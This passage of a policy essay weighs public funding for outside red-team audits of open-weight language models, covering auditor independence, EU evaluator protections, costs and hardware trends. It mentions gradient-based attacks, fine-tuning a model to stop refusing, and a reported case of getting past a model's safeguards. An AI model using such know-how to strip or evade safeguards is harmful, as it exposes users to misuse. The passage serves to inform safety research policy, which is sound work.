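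The commitment could improve testing of some open-weight models, since Google, Meta and OpenAI have released them. But Moonshot AI and Mistral, which also release open-weight models, are not among the six companies. It is also too early to know whether the auditors will run gradient-based attacks or concentrate on the companies' internal controls, for which minimum standards are due by the end of January 2027.

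A hired auditor can solve the hardware problem because the company can supply the GPUs. But auditors who answer to the company that pays them are not independent, however careful they are, because the company can influence what they test and publish, and it decides whether to hire them again. Independent researchers choose their own questions but usually have to find their own hardware.

Besiroglu and colleagues think academics are well placed to criticise models because they can work independently of AI companies. They point to a Google employee who reportedly lost their job over a paper on the risks of large language models. They recommend that developers, governments and civil society set up a task force to work out how to conduct and fund outside audits.

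Developers could pay without choosing the auditors. A board like the one Bucknall and Trager suggest could assess applications, or a government could set up the independently run access programme that Mozilla recommends. Several developers already contribute to grant programmes in which someone else selects the projects.

The EU code prohibits developers from taking legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. Thinking Machines Lab's grant terms set no such limit on delays. The code may not protect someone who only downloads the weights, because it refers to evaluators whom the developer selects using published criteria.

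### Would subsidies help attackers?

Anyone can misuse a published attack, including one developed with the help of public money. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that publishing prompt-injection techniques may not always promote safety. They argue that open research is still more likely to produce good results than keeping weaknesses secret, but they don't measure the effects of either.

The danger of publishing the text of an attack on an open-weight model depends on the attacker's access to the model. Attackers who have the weights gain little from the text, because they can cheaply fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The text may help much more if an attacker can reach the model only through a company's service, at least until the company adds a filter.

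A funder could reduce this risk by asking auditors to publish their success rates and costs but withhold working attack texts. The auditors could share the texts privately with the developer and the main hosts. Other researchers would then find it harder to check the results, but a shared service could let a second team rerun the attacks without making them public. The service could also vet its users and record what they ran.

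Refusing to subsidise audits would do little to stop a well-funded attacker, who can already rent enough GPUs for a few days to attack K3. It would mainly affect researchers who can't afford to rent them.

### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

Research money in the United States is scarce. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Researchers also ask NAIRR for far more GPU time than it has, so every hour reserved for audits would come from another project.

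Many audits don't need a GPU cluster. FAR.AI got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards with a very simple test, so showing that they are weak doesn't require spending $40,000 on gradient searches. A public funder could require applicants to try cheaper attacks first, and fund GPUs only if those attacks fail. Where engineers are the main shortage, the same money might achieve more if spent on salaries.

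The case for public funding is strongest when those cheaper attacks fail. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies may test their models too little because customers find AI risks hard to judge. An audit of an open-weight model also benefits everyone who uses the model, but no single user has much reason to pay for the audit. A $40,000 audit is small compared with the $35 million that NAIRR's operations centre will receive over five years.

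### Will falling costs solve the problem?

The cost of attacking a model of a given size should fall as GPUs and attack methods improve, but the largest open models have grown. K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, which came out 18 months earlier. K3 takes up only about 2.3 times as much memory (1,561 GB compared with 671 GB) because it uses a 4-bit format, while R1 uses 8 bits per parameter.

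GPUs have gained memory at a similar pace. R1 fits on a server with eight H200s, and K3 fits on one with eight B300s. A tester with the newest hardware can therefore still attack the largest open model on one server, but it costs $76 an hour, compared with $43 for the H200 server. Anyone who bought H200s for R1 would need twice as many for K3. Faster attack methods don't remove the need to fit the model's weights in memory.

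The trend could change. Mistral Large 4 came out three months after K3 and is much smaller. Rental prices could also fall, although they rose in 2026.

Even if computing costs fall quickly, waiting for them to fall is risky with open-weight models. In a few years, a researcher may be able to attack K3 on a single affordable machine, but by then companies may have built the model into many products.
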